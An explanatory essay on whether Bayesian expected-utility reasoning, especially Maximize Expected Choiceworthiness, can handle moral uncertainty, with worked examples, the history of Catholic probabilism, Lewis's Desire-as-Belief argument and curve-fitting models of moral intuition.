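# Can Bayesian expected-utility reasoning handle moral uncertainty when values are poorly known?

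## What does a Bayesian approach to moral uncertainty propose?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about basic moral principles or values, such as whether animals matter morally or how much people owe to strangers. Philosophers distinguish it from empirical uncertainty, which concerns non-moral facts such as what an act will cause. Several philosophers have proposed handling both kinds in the same way. On this proposal, a person gives each moral view a probability, works out how strong the case for each option would be if that view were true, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. The Bayesian version adds a rule for updating the probabilities in light of new evidence.

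*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with the example of Alice, who has £20. She can spend it on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. If she doubted that the nets would reach the children, her uncertainty would be empirical, and a report from the field might settle it. But even if she knew all the relevant facts about the nets and the meal, she might still be morally uncertain about whether she is obligated to donate, because she doesn't know how strong her duties to distant strangers are.

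Sometimes a person cannot tell which kind of uncertainty she has. In another of their cases, Sophie is sure that it would be wrong to eat a chicken if chickens are persons, but unsure whether they are. She may not know enough about what chickens can experience, or she may not know which experiences make a creature a person in the morally relevant sense, and she has no idea which of these is behind her doubt.

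MacAskill and colleagues think that nearly everyone should be uncertain about many moral questions, because ethics is hard and thoughtful people who have studied it disagree. People also tend to be overconfident. In psychological studies, subjects who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can score moral answers this way, but it is reasonable to infer from other subjects that people are overconfident about ethics too.

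### Credences and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Her credence in no rain should be 0.2, because credences in a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities should add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates a well-known argument for this rule with a pair of bets. In the example, a person has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. If she bets in line with her credences, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Only one ticket will pay out, so she will lose $5 whether or not the claim is true.

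The case in which Alice doubts the charity can illustrate how evidence changes credences, using made-up numbers. Before she looks into it, her credence that the charity is reliable, called her prior, is 0.8. Then she reads an audit that found missing nets. She thinks a reliable charity would get such an audit 10% of the time and an unreliable one 60% of the time. These probabilities of the evidence, given that each hypothesis is true, are called likelihoods.

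Before the audit, then, Alice's credence in "reliable, with a bad audit" was 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and her credence in "unreliable, with a bad audit" was 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The remaining 0.80 lay on possibilities in which the audit was good. The audit was bad, so she drops those possibilities to zero and scales up the other two by a common factor until they add up to 1. Multiplying by five gives 0.4 and 0.6. Her new credence that the charity is reliable, her posterior, is 0.4. Bayes' rule puts the whole procedure in one line, where H is the hypothesis and E the evidence:

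P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

Here that is 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 0.4.

The prior matters a great deal. If a friend of Alice's began with a credence of 0.99 in the charity and agreed with her about both likelihoods, the friend would end up at about 0.94 after reading the same audit. Bayesians disagree about which priors are acceptable. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also want people to spread their credence evenly over certain possibilities unless they have a reason not to.

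In the moral case, H is a claim such as "Alice's duties to distant strangers are as strong as her duties to her neighbors." E might be an intuition about a thought experiment, or the discovery that a careful thinker disagrees. The arithmetic stays the same, but the likelihoods are hard to specify.

### Expected utility

To work out what to do, decision theorists combine credences with utilities, which are numbers that represent how strong the reasons are for bringing about each possible outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Standard decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

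Maximizing expected utility differs from picking the option most likely to be best, as a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through it with numbers. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. If a complete cure has a utility of 100, partial relief 90, and death −100, then drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A has 90.

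So Jill should prescribe drug A, even though she is certain that it isn't the best drug for her patient. With these utilities, B would be the better choice only if she were more than 95% confident that it was the cure.

### Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness

The best-known form of the proposal carries this calculation over to ethics. Moral theories take the place of possible outcomes, and choiceworthiness takes the place of utility. The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given moral theory. Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness, or MEC, is the rule that a morally uncertain person should choose the option A with the highest value of

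EC(A) = Σ P(T) · c_T(A)

where P(T) is her credence in theory T, c_T(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to T, and the sum runs over all the theories she takes seriously.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates the formula with a lottery winner who wants to do the right thing with the money. She is torn between an impartial view, on which she should do the most good she can for anyone, and a view on which she has special obligations to her close family. Giving to a malaria charity is vastly better than giving to her relatives on the impartial view, but slightly worse on the family view, which she finds more likely.

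| Option | Impartial view (credence 0.4) | Family view (credence 0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 1000 | 40 | 400 + 24 = 424 |
| Family | 10 | 60 | 4 + 36 = 40 |

By MEC she should give the money to the charity, against the view she thinks more probable. The reason lies in the stakes, meaning the difference in choiceworthiness between the two options on each view. They are 990 on the impartial view and only 20 on the family view. In fact the charity would still win if her credence in the impartial view were as low as 2%. Makins compares this sensitivity to stakes with wearing a seatbelt: drivers don't expect to crash, but a crash would be so bad that they prepare for it anyway. (A rival rule, on which she should simply follow her most probable theory, would send the money to her family.)

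Much of the case for treating moral uncertainty this way is an appeal to consistency. Makins notes that people don't use one decision theory for the weather and another for elections or financial markets, so anyone who wants a separate one for ethics needs to argue for it. MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point with the example of Sophie. If moral and empirical doubts required different rules, she might have reason to go to great expense to find out which kind of doubt she had before ordering the chicken, and they find that bizarre.

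This argument makes MEC the default, but MacAskill and colleagues accept that it can be no stronger than expected utility theory itself. If the right way to handle empirical risk turned out to be more cautious than plain averaging, they would want the same caution about moral risk. They also defend MEC only when the person has well-defined credences, each theory ranks the options and specifies how large the gaps between them are, and those gaps are comparable across theories. The last condition is the most contested. For simplicity they mostly assume that the person knows all the facts, but the formula can accommodate empirical uncertainty if c_T(A) is itself an average over A's possible outcomes.

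### When the values are poorly known

Makins stipulates every number in the lottery example. A real lottery winner would have to guess most of them and could make mistakes in several places.

She might have the wrong list of theories. She may never have heard of the true moral view, or what she calls the impartial view may really be many views. For instance, she might be almost sure that benefits to the worse off count for more, but have very little idea how much more. Each possible weighting is then a slightly different theory, and she has to divide her credence among them.

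The numbers inside each theory may also be guesses. This is obvious with moral weight, which is how much one being's welfare counts relative to another's. If Sophie decided that chickens count for something, she would still need to know whether a chicken's suffering matters a tenth as much as a similar amount of human suffering, or a ten-thousandth. In the lottery case, the value of helping relatives on the family view would have to rise from 60 to more than 700 to change the answer. But that is because Makins chose a lopsided example, and many real choices are closer.

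The result also depends on the exchange rate between the theories. A score of 1000 on the impartial view and a score of 60 on the family view can go into the same sum only if both use the same unit. If the winner has overstated the impartial view's unit and should divide all its scores by more than 33, the family option comes out ahead. Dividing the scores doesn't change how the impartial view ranks the options or the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so she can't discover the mistake by studying that view more closely.

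Mistakes about value can therefore do more damage than mistakes about probability. A credence can't go above 1, so someone who gives the impartial view a credence of 0.4 can understate it by at most a factor of 2.5. There is no comparable limit on the error in a guess about choiceworthiness or an exchange rate.

### Where the idea comes from

Catholic theologians argued about acting under moral doubt before anyone had put probability on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 1570s Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican at Salamanca, taught that a person may act on a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable, a doctrine called probabilism. Schuessler (2026) explains in *Probabilitas* that a probable opinion at the time was one backed by wise people and good arguments, so an opinion and its opposite could both be probable. Jesuits became the most prominent developers of probabilism, though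 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to them a stricter rule, that the principle permitting an act must be at least as probable as the one forbidding it. In the seventeenth century the Jansenists, a rigorist movement within the Church, opposed probabilism. According to Catholic Answers' *Probabilism* (2019), the Jansenist theologian Sinnichius held that one may not follow even a most probable opinion in favor of liberty, a position that Pope Alexander VIII condemned in 1690. Blaise Pascal attacked probabilism in his *Provincial Letters*, and his correspondence with Pierre de Fermat in 1654 helped give expected value its mathematical form. A later Catholic system, compensationism, won few followers but came fairly close to combining probabilism with expected value. It held that the graver a law was and the more likely it was to apply, the greater the benefit a person needed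 before risking a breach of it.

The modern debate about moral uncertainty dates from the late twentieth century, with papers by James Hudson in 1989 and Edward Gracely in 1996, and it grew partly out of arguments about abortion. The first modern book on the subject, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (Lockhart 2000), adapted decision theory to moral choices and concluded that people should sometimes act against what they feel to be right. Weatherson's review of the book describes an everyday experience behind the debate: people who reject the arguments against eating meat may still feel a moral doubt about a sirloin steak that they rarely feel about a tofu curry. In 2020, MacAskill and colleagues described their own book as only the second modern one on the subject and counted fewer than twenty articles that dealt with it at length. Five years later, Makins described a boom in work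 on the subject.

### Three separate claims

The Bayesian proposal bundles together three claims:

1. Moral claims have probabilities.
2. Evidence can revise those probabilities.
3. People should act on the resulting expectation.

One can accept some of these and reject others. Someone who thinks that moral judgments express attitudes rather than describe anything may deny that a moral claim can be 40% likely, and the rest of the proposal depends on such probabilities. Someone else may grant that people have moral credences but doubt that intuitions are evidence of anything, which would leave no evidence for applying Bayes' rule. MEC could survive that objection, since its formula takes credences as given, whatever their origin. Apart from their case for modesty, MacAskill and colleagues set aside what credences people ought to have in moral theories.

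A person can also revise her moral credences without averaging over them. Gracely thought that people should act on the theory most likely to be right. Other critics, including Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, can agree that moral belief comes in degrees, but they hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever she believes about them.

Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* discusses three of the most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty. One is about giving moral claims probabilities between 0 and 1, and it bears on the first claim. The other two bear on the third claim. They are whether anyone can compare values across competing theories, and what to do about uncertainty over MEC itself. MEC is a claim about how people ought to act, so someone who is unsure about ethics may well be unsure about MEC too.

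## Can moral claims have probabilities at all?

Few people object to talk of a 1-in-1,000 chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth. Many more, as Sepielli points out, would object to talk of a 35% chance that utilitarianism is true. (Utilitarianism is the view that people should always do whatever produces the most well-being.) Some may only dislike the precision and might accept a range such as 20% to 50%. But other arguments, if they worked, would rule out every number strictly between 0 and 1, leaving MEC with nothing to average.

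### Necessary truths

Philosophers usually take basic moral truths to be necessary, like the truths of mathematics. If it is wrong to torture people for fun, for example, this presumably could not have been otherwise. Necessity makes uncertainty about moral claims hard to represent in probability theory as philosophers commonly set it up. They treat a proposition as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, and give the set of all worlds a probability of 1. A necessary truth holds in every world, so its probability is 1, and a necessary falsehood has a probability of 0. The lottery winner who gives the impartial view a credence of 0.4 is therefore breaking the rules of probability, whichever moral view is true.

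Sepielli finds a similar problem with several interpretations of "probability." If a probability is an objective chance, a necessary truth has no chance of being false. If it is a frequency, there is nothing to count, because basic moral claims aren't true on some occasions and false on others. If it is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, and evidence works by ruling out possible worlds, then no evidence can bear on a claim that is true in all of them or in none.

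Mathematicians are in the same position, and they still have reasonable degrees of confidence. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler made a conjecture which implies that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. For nearly two centuries nobody found an exception, which was some reason to believe the conjecture. Then in 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find one: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. So the conjecture was necessarily false, and on the possible-worlds model its probability was always 0. But a mathematician who gave it a credence of 0.8 in 1960 was not unreasonable, given what she could check.

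The natural reply to the objection is that a credence measures how strongly a limited reasoner's evidence supports a claim, not how easily the claim could have been false. Beckstead (2013) treats moral inquiry this way, using the model of a scientist who fits a curve to imperfect measurements. The scientist assigns prior probabilities to hypotheses about the true curve and about the measurement errors, then updates on the data. Her priors depend partly on general standards, such as a preference for simple hypotheses, and partly on hunches. This would all work the same way if the true curve could not have been otherwise. Beckstead says that the analysis applies to ethics literally and not just as an analogy, though it requires moral intuitions to serve as data.

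The formal repair is to add more possibilities. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) build each possibility from a complete set of non-moral facts and a complete set of moral facts. Since people don't know which moral theory is correct, they can combine the same non-moral facts with many different sets of moral facts. In *Moral Uncertainty and Desire as Belief*, Weatherson (2018) accepts that some of these "worlds" are metaphysically impossible and sees no harm in it. The lottery winner can then assign probability 0.4 to the worlds where the impartial view is true and 0.6 to the rest, and her credences obey all the usual rules.

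This repair may work better in ethics than in mathematics. Euler's conjecture contradicts ordinary arithmetic, so a perfect logician would give it a credence of 0, and the mathematician's credence of 0.8 falls short of that ideal. A false moral theory need not contradict itself or anything else a person accepts, so she can be unsure whether it is true without making a logical mistake. The difficulty arises only when she is unsure what a theory implies, for example whether a theory based on hypothetical agreements would permit eating meat.

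Sepielli thinks that moral probabilities must be more than levels of confidence, though people plainly have those. A Nazi's strong confidence in his moral views should not excuse him, and whether that confidence was well grounded seems to be what matters. Also, a person deciding what to do normally thinks about the question in front of her, not about her own state of mind. Sepielli therefore prefers what he calls epistemic probabilities. When someone says that Caligula probably went insane because of an illness, she expresses a credence about Caligula without reporting anything about herself, and whether she is right doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

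He thinks that moral claims can have probabilities of this kind. An example is the claim that one ought to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. One possible reason against pushing him is the Doctrine of Double Effect, roughly the principle that it is worse to intend a harm than merely to foresee it. If the doctrine is false, the claim becomes more probable but not certain, because there could be other reasons not to push.

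This account still has a gap. Relative to all the facts, every truth has a probability of 1, so an intermediate probability must be relative to only some of the facts. For a coin toss, it is easy to say which facts are left out, such as the future and the coin's microscopic structure. But basic moral truths aren't hidden in either of these ways, and if people can discover them by reflection alone, all of them might seem equally accessible. Sepielli suggests that some are harder to reach than others by whatever means people gain moral knowledge, though he doesn't develop the idea. Euler's conjecture makes it plausible, because the counterexample took nearly two hundred years to find, even though anyone could in principle have found it with pencil and paper.

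### If moral judgments are not beliefs

This reply assumes that there is a moral claim to be more or less confident in. Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgments are beliefs. On the simple version that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe in *Metaethical Implications*, a chapter of their book, someone who makes a moral judgment expresses a desire. A desire can be strong or weak, but it can't be 40% likely to be true. MacAskill and colleagues still treat moral uncertainty as a fact that any plausible theory of moral judgment has to account for.

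The difficulty for non-cognitivists comes from a distinction Michael Smith drew in 2002. Someone can be equally sure that selfishly lying to a friend is wrong and that killing an innocent person is wrong, yet think the killing far worse. Smith called the degree of confidence "certitude" and the degree of wrongness "importance." Beliefs can account for both, since certitude is how strongly a person holds the belief and importance is part of what she believes. A desire has only one obvious magnitude, its strength, but MEC requires two because it multiplies a credence by a degree of choiceworthiness.

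Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril describe two kinds of non-cognitivist account of moral certitude in *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*. Some non-cognitivists identify certitude with an ordinary belief about something non-moral, such as whether an act falls under a certain description. Ordinary beliefs can have probabilities, so Bayesian reasoning can still apply. Others identify certitude with a feature of the desire other than its strength. Makins, for example, suggested in 2021 that a morally uncertain person is ambivalent, meaning that her motivation to do something conflicts with her motivation to avoid it. It is less clear why degrees of ambivalence should behave like probabilities.

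Cohen and colleagues tested whether people's moral judgments behave like probabilities. They looked at additivity, the rule that credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1, so a credence of 0.8 in rain requires a credence of 0.2 in no rain. Desires need not follow this rule. If a host will serve either tea or coffee, a guest can want tea very much and coffee just as much. Degrees of belief should therefore come closer to additivity than degrees of desire. This let the researchers check whether moral judgments were more like beliefs or desires.

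Their first study, with 389 participants from an Israeli online panel, set the benchmarks. In one dilemma, a person is choosing between a big trip to India and one to South America. Depending on the question, participants reported how strongly they believed that they would go to one of these places or how much they wanted to. They answered by moving a slider, and the researchers converted its position into a number from 0 to 100. Nobody rated both sides of the same dilemma. The researchers averaged the answers for each side and measured how far the sum of the two averages was from 100. If the averages were 60 for India and 55 for South America, for example, the distance would be 15. Beliefs did come closer to additivity than desires, and the importance of the dilemma made no detectable difference.

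The second study added moral dilemmas, such as whether to let in refugees from Africa or send them back. Each of its 355 participants answered only one type of question.

| Type of judgment | Average distance from additivity |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | 7.04 |
| Moral judgments | 10.75 |
| Desires | 16.62 |

Cohen and colleagues found that moral judgments were significantly more additive than desires and did not differ significantly from beliefs. The second finding does not establish that moral judgments resemble beliefs, because a study can miss a real difference. A separate Bayesian analysis comparing the two gave no evidence either way about whether they were similar. Still, the data fit a resemblance to beliefs about 9.6 times better than a resemblance to desires. But the three groups answered different dilemmas, so some of the gap may be due to the questions.

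The averages also call for caution because they can be additive even when no individual's answers are. If half of the participants answered 90 to both sides of a dilemma and the other half answered 10 to both, the averages would be 50 and 50. The wording of the question is also ambiguous. Participants said to what extent they deemed an act appropriate, so someone who answers 70 might be 70% sure that it is appropriate, or completely sure that it is fairly appropriate. Smith wanted to keep these two meanings apart.

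The Bayesian proposal is about how people should think, which experiments on how they do think can't settle. If moral judgments had turned out to be far from additive, a Bayesian could have said that people reason badly about ethics. And the additivity that Cohen and colleagues found doesn't show that rationality requires it. The betting argument for additivity is also harder to apply to moral claims, since nobody can settle a bet on utilitarianism. The results do challenge non-cognitivists who identify certitude with something like ambivalence, because they now have to explain why certitude comes in roughly additive degrees. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether non-cognitivists can explain this.

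### Lewis's argument against Desire as Belief

A third study, with 717 participants, used the same 21 moral dilemmas for all three types of question. Desires were closer to additive than in the earlier, non-moral dilemmas, and they correlated with moral judgments. Cohen and colleagues had predicted this because they assumed that people tend to want something to the extent that they judge it morally right. David Lewis argued in 1988 that a simple version of this idea cannot be a requirement of rationality, and he published a shorter proof in 1996.

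Let A be any proposition and let A° be the claim that A would be good. For simplicity, everything is either good, with a value of 1, or not good, with a value of 0. The thesis that Lewis called Desire as Belief is that a rational person's desire for A equals her credence that A is good:

V(A) = C(A°)

Lewis was defending David Hume's view that beliefs alone don't rationally require any particular desires. But his argument also seems to threaten expected moral value. If goodness can only be 1 or 0, the expected goodness of A is the credence that A is good, so the equation looks like a simple case of MEC. Graham Oddie went further, saying the argument poses "a massive problem for realism about value" (quoted in Campbell 2017, *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*).

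The proof needs one more premise, usually called Invariance, which is that learning that A is true doesn't change how much a person values A. It goes as follows:

1. By Desire as Belief, the value of A is C(A°).
2. If the person learns A, she updates her credences. Desire as Belief still applies, so the value of A is now C(A° | A), her earlier credence that A is good given that A is true.
3. By Invariance, these two values are equal.
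4. So C(A° | A) = C(A°), which means that A and "A is good" are independent.

This is already odd, because the two are often evidence for each other. As Weatherson notes, if a person of good moral judgment makes a decision, that is a reason to think it was the right one. Lewis showed that even if the two start out independent, ordinary Bayesian updating can make them dependent.

In a hypothetical town about to vote on banning fireworks, a resident has a credence of 0.5 that the ban will pass and 0.5 that it would be good, and she treats the two as independent. She then learns that at least one of these is true, which a cynical friend on the council might express by saying that if the ban fails, the town will have missed something good. She rules out the possibility that the ban will fail and would not be good, and scales up her credences in the other three possibilities.

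| Possibility | Before | After learning "A or A is good" |
|---|---|---|
| The ban passes and is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The ban passes and is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The ban fails but would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The ban fails and would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Credence that the ban is good** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **Credence that it is good, given that it passes** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

By Desire as Belief, she should now want the ban to degree 2/3. If she then learns that it has passed, she should want it only to degree 1/2, which violates Invariance. The same thing can happen whenever the credences in A and in A° are both strictly between 0 and 1. Requiring only that desires roughly match credences doesn't help, because the gap between them can be large, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief*. We therefore have to give up one of the three assumptions, Desire as Belief,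 Invariance, or Bayesian updating, and Lewis gave up the first.

### Which assumption is at fault?

In the fireworks case, it is hard to see why the resident should respect Invariance. She became more confident that the ban was good only because she knew that at least one of two claims was true. When she hears that the ban has passed, she knows which claim is true and loses that extra reason for thinking the ban good, so it makes sense for her to want it a little less. Bradley and List conclude more generally that Lewis's argument is valid only in cases where it is unsound, because the contradiction arises only if A and "A is good" are correlated, either at the outset or after some update, and in those cases there is no good reason to insist on Invariance.

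They also describe a model in which Desire as Belief and Invariance can both hold. It separates moral from non-moral facts and treats them as independent. It applies Desire as Belief only to purely non-moral propositions whose goodness is a purely moral matter. The independence survives as long as a person learns only non-moral facts. But some propositions mix the two kinds, such as "The ban will pass or it would be good." Much real moral evidence is also mixed, including the decisions of people with good judgment, so the model covers only some of the cases that matter.

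Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject Invariance on more general grounds. Lewis was working within Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the value of a proposition is usually taken to be how welcome the news of its truth would be. News that a person already expects is worth little. Someone who is almost certain to survive the day will not be thrilled to hear that she will. Formally, the value of a proposition that is certain to be true, T, is an average of the values of A and not-A:

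V(T) = V(A) · P(A) + V(¬A) · P(¬A)

As P(A) approaches 1, the second term goes to zero and V(A) approaches V(T), which Jeffrey held constant. So the value of good news moves toward neutral as the news becomes certain, which violates Invariance.

A believer in objective goodness might object that saving a life doesn't become less good when it becomes more likely. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that only the numbers change, and that the ranking of possible worlds from better to worse can stay fixed. Their reply therefore depends on a choice of scale. They acknowledge that one could also save Invariance by keeping Jeffrey's formula and letting the value of T vary. Anyone who prefers that convention needs another answer to Lewis.

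John Broome had already supplied one. In *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), Broome argued that Humeans and their opponents alike should accept that a rational person wants things in proportion to their expected goodness, and that neither side needs Desire as Belief. If G_i is the claim that the world is good to degree i, his version is

V(A) = Σ i · P(G_i | A)

The probabilities here are conditional on A, so learning A doesn't change the result if the levels of goodness stay fixed. The last row of the fireworks table shows a simplified case, in which the credence that the ban is good, given that it passes, stays at 1/2 when the overall credence that it is good rises to 2/3.

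Broome's version also allows for degrees of goodness. Stefánsson and Bradley show why these are needed with a case in which two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard and may drown. Saving Ann would almost certainly be good, so Desire as Belief implies that the desire to save her should be close to 1. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, but a credence cannot exceed 1. Stefánsson and Bradley conclude that the simple form of Desire as Belief is false, even though Lewis's argument against it fails.

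MEC doesn't have this problem, because it keeps credence and value separate. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, someone has a credence of 0.5 that eating meat is permissible, and assigns it a value of 10 if it is and −100 if it isn't. Its expected moral value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, which can't be a credence because credences range from 0 to 1.

In *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief*, Schwarz finds another odd consequence of the simple equation. He imagines Frederic, whose only basic desire is that things be as they ought to be, and who therefore wants each thing exactly as much as he believes it ought to be so. In Jeffrey's theory, Frederic's credence that A ought to be the case must then equal his credence, given A, that everything is as it should be. Suppose A would guarantee that everything is as it should be, but everything could also be as it should be without A.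 Then Frederic must be certain that A ought to be the case, but also give some credence to the claim that not-A ought to be the case. So he can't rule out that both are obligatory, even if he has never seen any reason to believe in moral dilemmas. Like the case of Ann and Bob, this looks like a reason to drop the equation rather than to give up moral credences.

Hájek and Pettit try to save the equation. They observe that Lewis assumed that "A is good" expresses the same proposition whatever the person's credences are. If "good" is indexical, like "here" or "I," its content can shift as her credences change, and the proof does not rule out shifts that keep the equation true. Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it too easy, since nothing would then make A° the claim that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit reply that several respectable theories do make moral terms depend on the agent's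 state of mind. On one version of consequentialism, for instance, the right act is the one that maximizes expected goodness by the agent's own credences.

This loophole may work for Humeans' opponents, but it would create a serious problem for a Bayesian about ethics. If the resident's evidence changes what "the ban is good" means, her credences of 1/2 and 2/3 are in two different claims, and it is hard to say what she has learned about the original one. Stefánsson and Bradley accept a milder shift in meaning, because if the zero point of value moves as people learn things, so does the set of worlds at each level of goodness. That shift amounts to relabeling a scale, like moving from Celsius to Kelvin.

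Campbell argues that if Desire as Belief is true, the credence that A is good must equal the credence that some good state of affairs obtains, given A. Independence then holds automatically, and Lewis is wrong to draw A and A° as two freely overlapping regions. But an earlier argument by Lewis seems to show that no single proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability in this way. Campbell points out that this result is controversial too.

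### Moral Newcomb problems

Brian Weatherson rejects the idea that people should act on their moral credences, and he once believed that Lewis had shown it to be incoherent. He would have liked Lewis to be right, but in *Desire as Belief and Moral Newcomb Problems* (2019) he says that the arguments don't work, so he cannot add them to his case against the idea.

His explanation uses a case in which Hero must choose between A and B. At present, the probability that A is good is 0.5 and the probability that B is good is 0.9. But Hero is known to be very good at choosing acts like A, so if she does A, it is certain to be good. She has no special skill with acts like B, so choosing B would leave its probability at 0.9. An onlooker should therefore hope that she does A. But it would be strange for Hero to choose A on the grounds that her choosing it would be evidence that it was good. If that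 were her reason, it is hard to see how she could be an expert.

Weatherson compares this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which an action is evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. Evidential decision theorists count such evidence in favor of the action, but causal decision theorists don't. Under an evidential version of moral expected value, Hero should maximize C(A° | A) and so choose A, while under a causal version she should maximize C(A°) and so choose B. The MEC formula as usually written is causal, because its credences don't depend on the act.

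Weatherson argues that Lewis's proof needs a premise from both the evidential and the causal version. It starts from V(A) = C(A°), which the evidential version rejects. It then averages the values of worlds by their probabilities given A, an evidential rule that the causal version rejects. So no one who treats moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty has to accept all of the premises. In a related earlier paper, *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek argued that Lewis's opponents could escape the proof by adopting a form of causal decision theory. Lewis's opponents could also say that the proof applies only to extremely idealized agents.

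The evidential version has its own puzzle, which shows that the choice of possibilities matters. Suppose each world records whether some factual claim is true and whether that world is good, and Hero gives each of the four resulting worlds a credence of 1/4. She then hears a convincing argument that it would be good if the claim were true. She rules out the world in which the claim is true and things are bad, and her credence in each of the other three rises to 1/3. The claim is true in only one of those three, so a purely moral argument has lowered her credence in a factual claim from 1/2 to 1/3.

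Weatherson offers two solutions. Hero could stop updating on moral claims in the usual Bayesian way, or each world could contain a full moral theory that evaluates every possible factual situation, including those that aren't actual. In the example, each of the two factual possibilities may be good or bad, which gives four theories. Combining these with the two factual possibilities gives eight worlds. The argument that Hero hears rules out two of the four worlds in which the claim is true and two of the four in which it is false, so her credence in the claim stays at 1/2. Weatherson considers it a drawback that these worlds can differ in ways that don't affect how anyone is disposed to act. MEC already assigns credences to whole theories, so its defenders would have to change little to adopt the second solution.

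## What can moral intuitions show, and how sure can they make us?

A Bayesian about ethics needs evidence to raise or lower her credence in a moral theory. The evidence philosophers cite most often is intuition, or how a case or principle strikes someone before she has reasoned her way to a view. For example, most people feel it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, and many philosophers count this against utilitarianism. How much it should count depends on how often such intuitions are wrong and whether their errors tend to be correlated.

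Beckstead (2013) addresses these questions in "How Could We Be So Wrong?", a chapter of *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, where he develops a comparison between moral inquiry and curve fitting. He takes the comparison from the economist Hanson (2002), who used it in *Why Health Is Not Special* to question common intuitions about health care.

### Moral theories as curves

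A scientist has measured one quantity at several values of another and plotted the results. She wants a curve that gives the true values at points she hasn't measured. Her measurements may be inaccurate because of a faulty scale or a subject's bad memory. Beckstead calls anything that makes measurements differ from the true values an error process.

A scientist can always find a curve that goes through every one of her data points. For seven points, a polynomial with seven adjustable coefficients is enough. But some of the points are wrong, and the curve bends to meet those too, so it usually misses her next measurements. She can add coefficients to fit the new points, but she may then get a very different curve that also predicts badly. Scientists call this overfitting. A straight line that runs close to most of the points will often predict better. Williamson (2023) adds in *Overfitting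 and Degrees of Freedom* that a curve through every point also hides bad measurements, because none of them stand out from it.

Bayesian curve fitting applies Bayes' rule to hypotheses that each combine a curve with an error process. Beckstead finds the same parts in ethics:

| | Science | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Recorded positions of a falling ball | Intuitions about cases and principles |
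| Curves | Possible paths of the ball | Moral theories |
| Error processes | Readings fall within an inch of the truth 95% of the time | Biases and other causes of mistaken judgments |
| Background theory | The ball never bounces above its starting height | Views about the nature of morality |

With several morally relevant factors, the curve becomes a surface. One axis might be total well-being and another equality, and the surface's height would represent how good the outcome is. A moral theory with a special clause for each troublesome case resembles the seven-coefficient polynomial.

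How closely a theory should fit the data depends on how much error the data contain. If a scientist knew her measurements were free of error, she could reject any curve that missed even one of them. If her instrument read "6" whatever she pointed it at, she would learn nothing from it and would have only her priors. Between these extremes, the more error she expects, the more readily she should attribute a misfit to error, and the more her priors matter.

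Beckstead describes someone undecided between rule consequentialism, on which people should follow the rules that have the best results, and a theory with many independent duties. The second theory presumably fits intuition better, but it has more parts to adjust. If she values simplicity and then learns that intuitions are less reliable than she thought, she should become more confident in rule consequentialism. He doesn't say how much more, because that would require actual priors and a detailed model of the errors in intuitions.

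### One intuition or three?

Suppose someone gives a theory a prior of 0.5, then thinks of a case in which its verdict seems plainly wrong. If the theory is false, she thinks, she had a 0.9 chance of reacting this way. If it is true, the chance was 0.3, because people do sometimes recoil from true moral claims. Her posterior is

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25

The reaction was three times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true, so it moved the odds on the theory from 1:1 to 1:3. Two more intuitions against the theory, each of the same strength, would move the odds to 1:27, a credence of about 0.04. This assumes that the errors are independent, so that if she knew whether the theory was true, learning one reaction would not help her predict the others.

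But the second and third cases may be small variations on the first, with a different vehicle and a different bridge. If so, whatever caused her first reaction, sound or not, will also cause the other two. After the first reaction, she will have the others whether or not the theory is true, so they give her no further evidence and her credence stays at 0.25.

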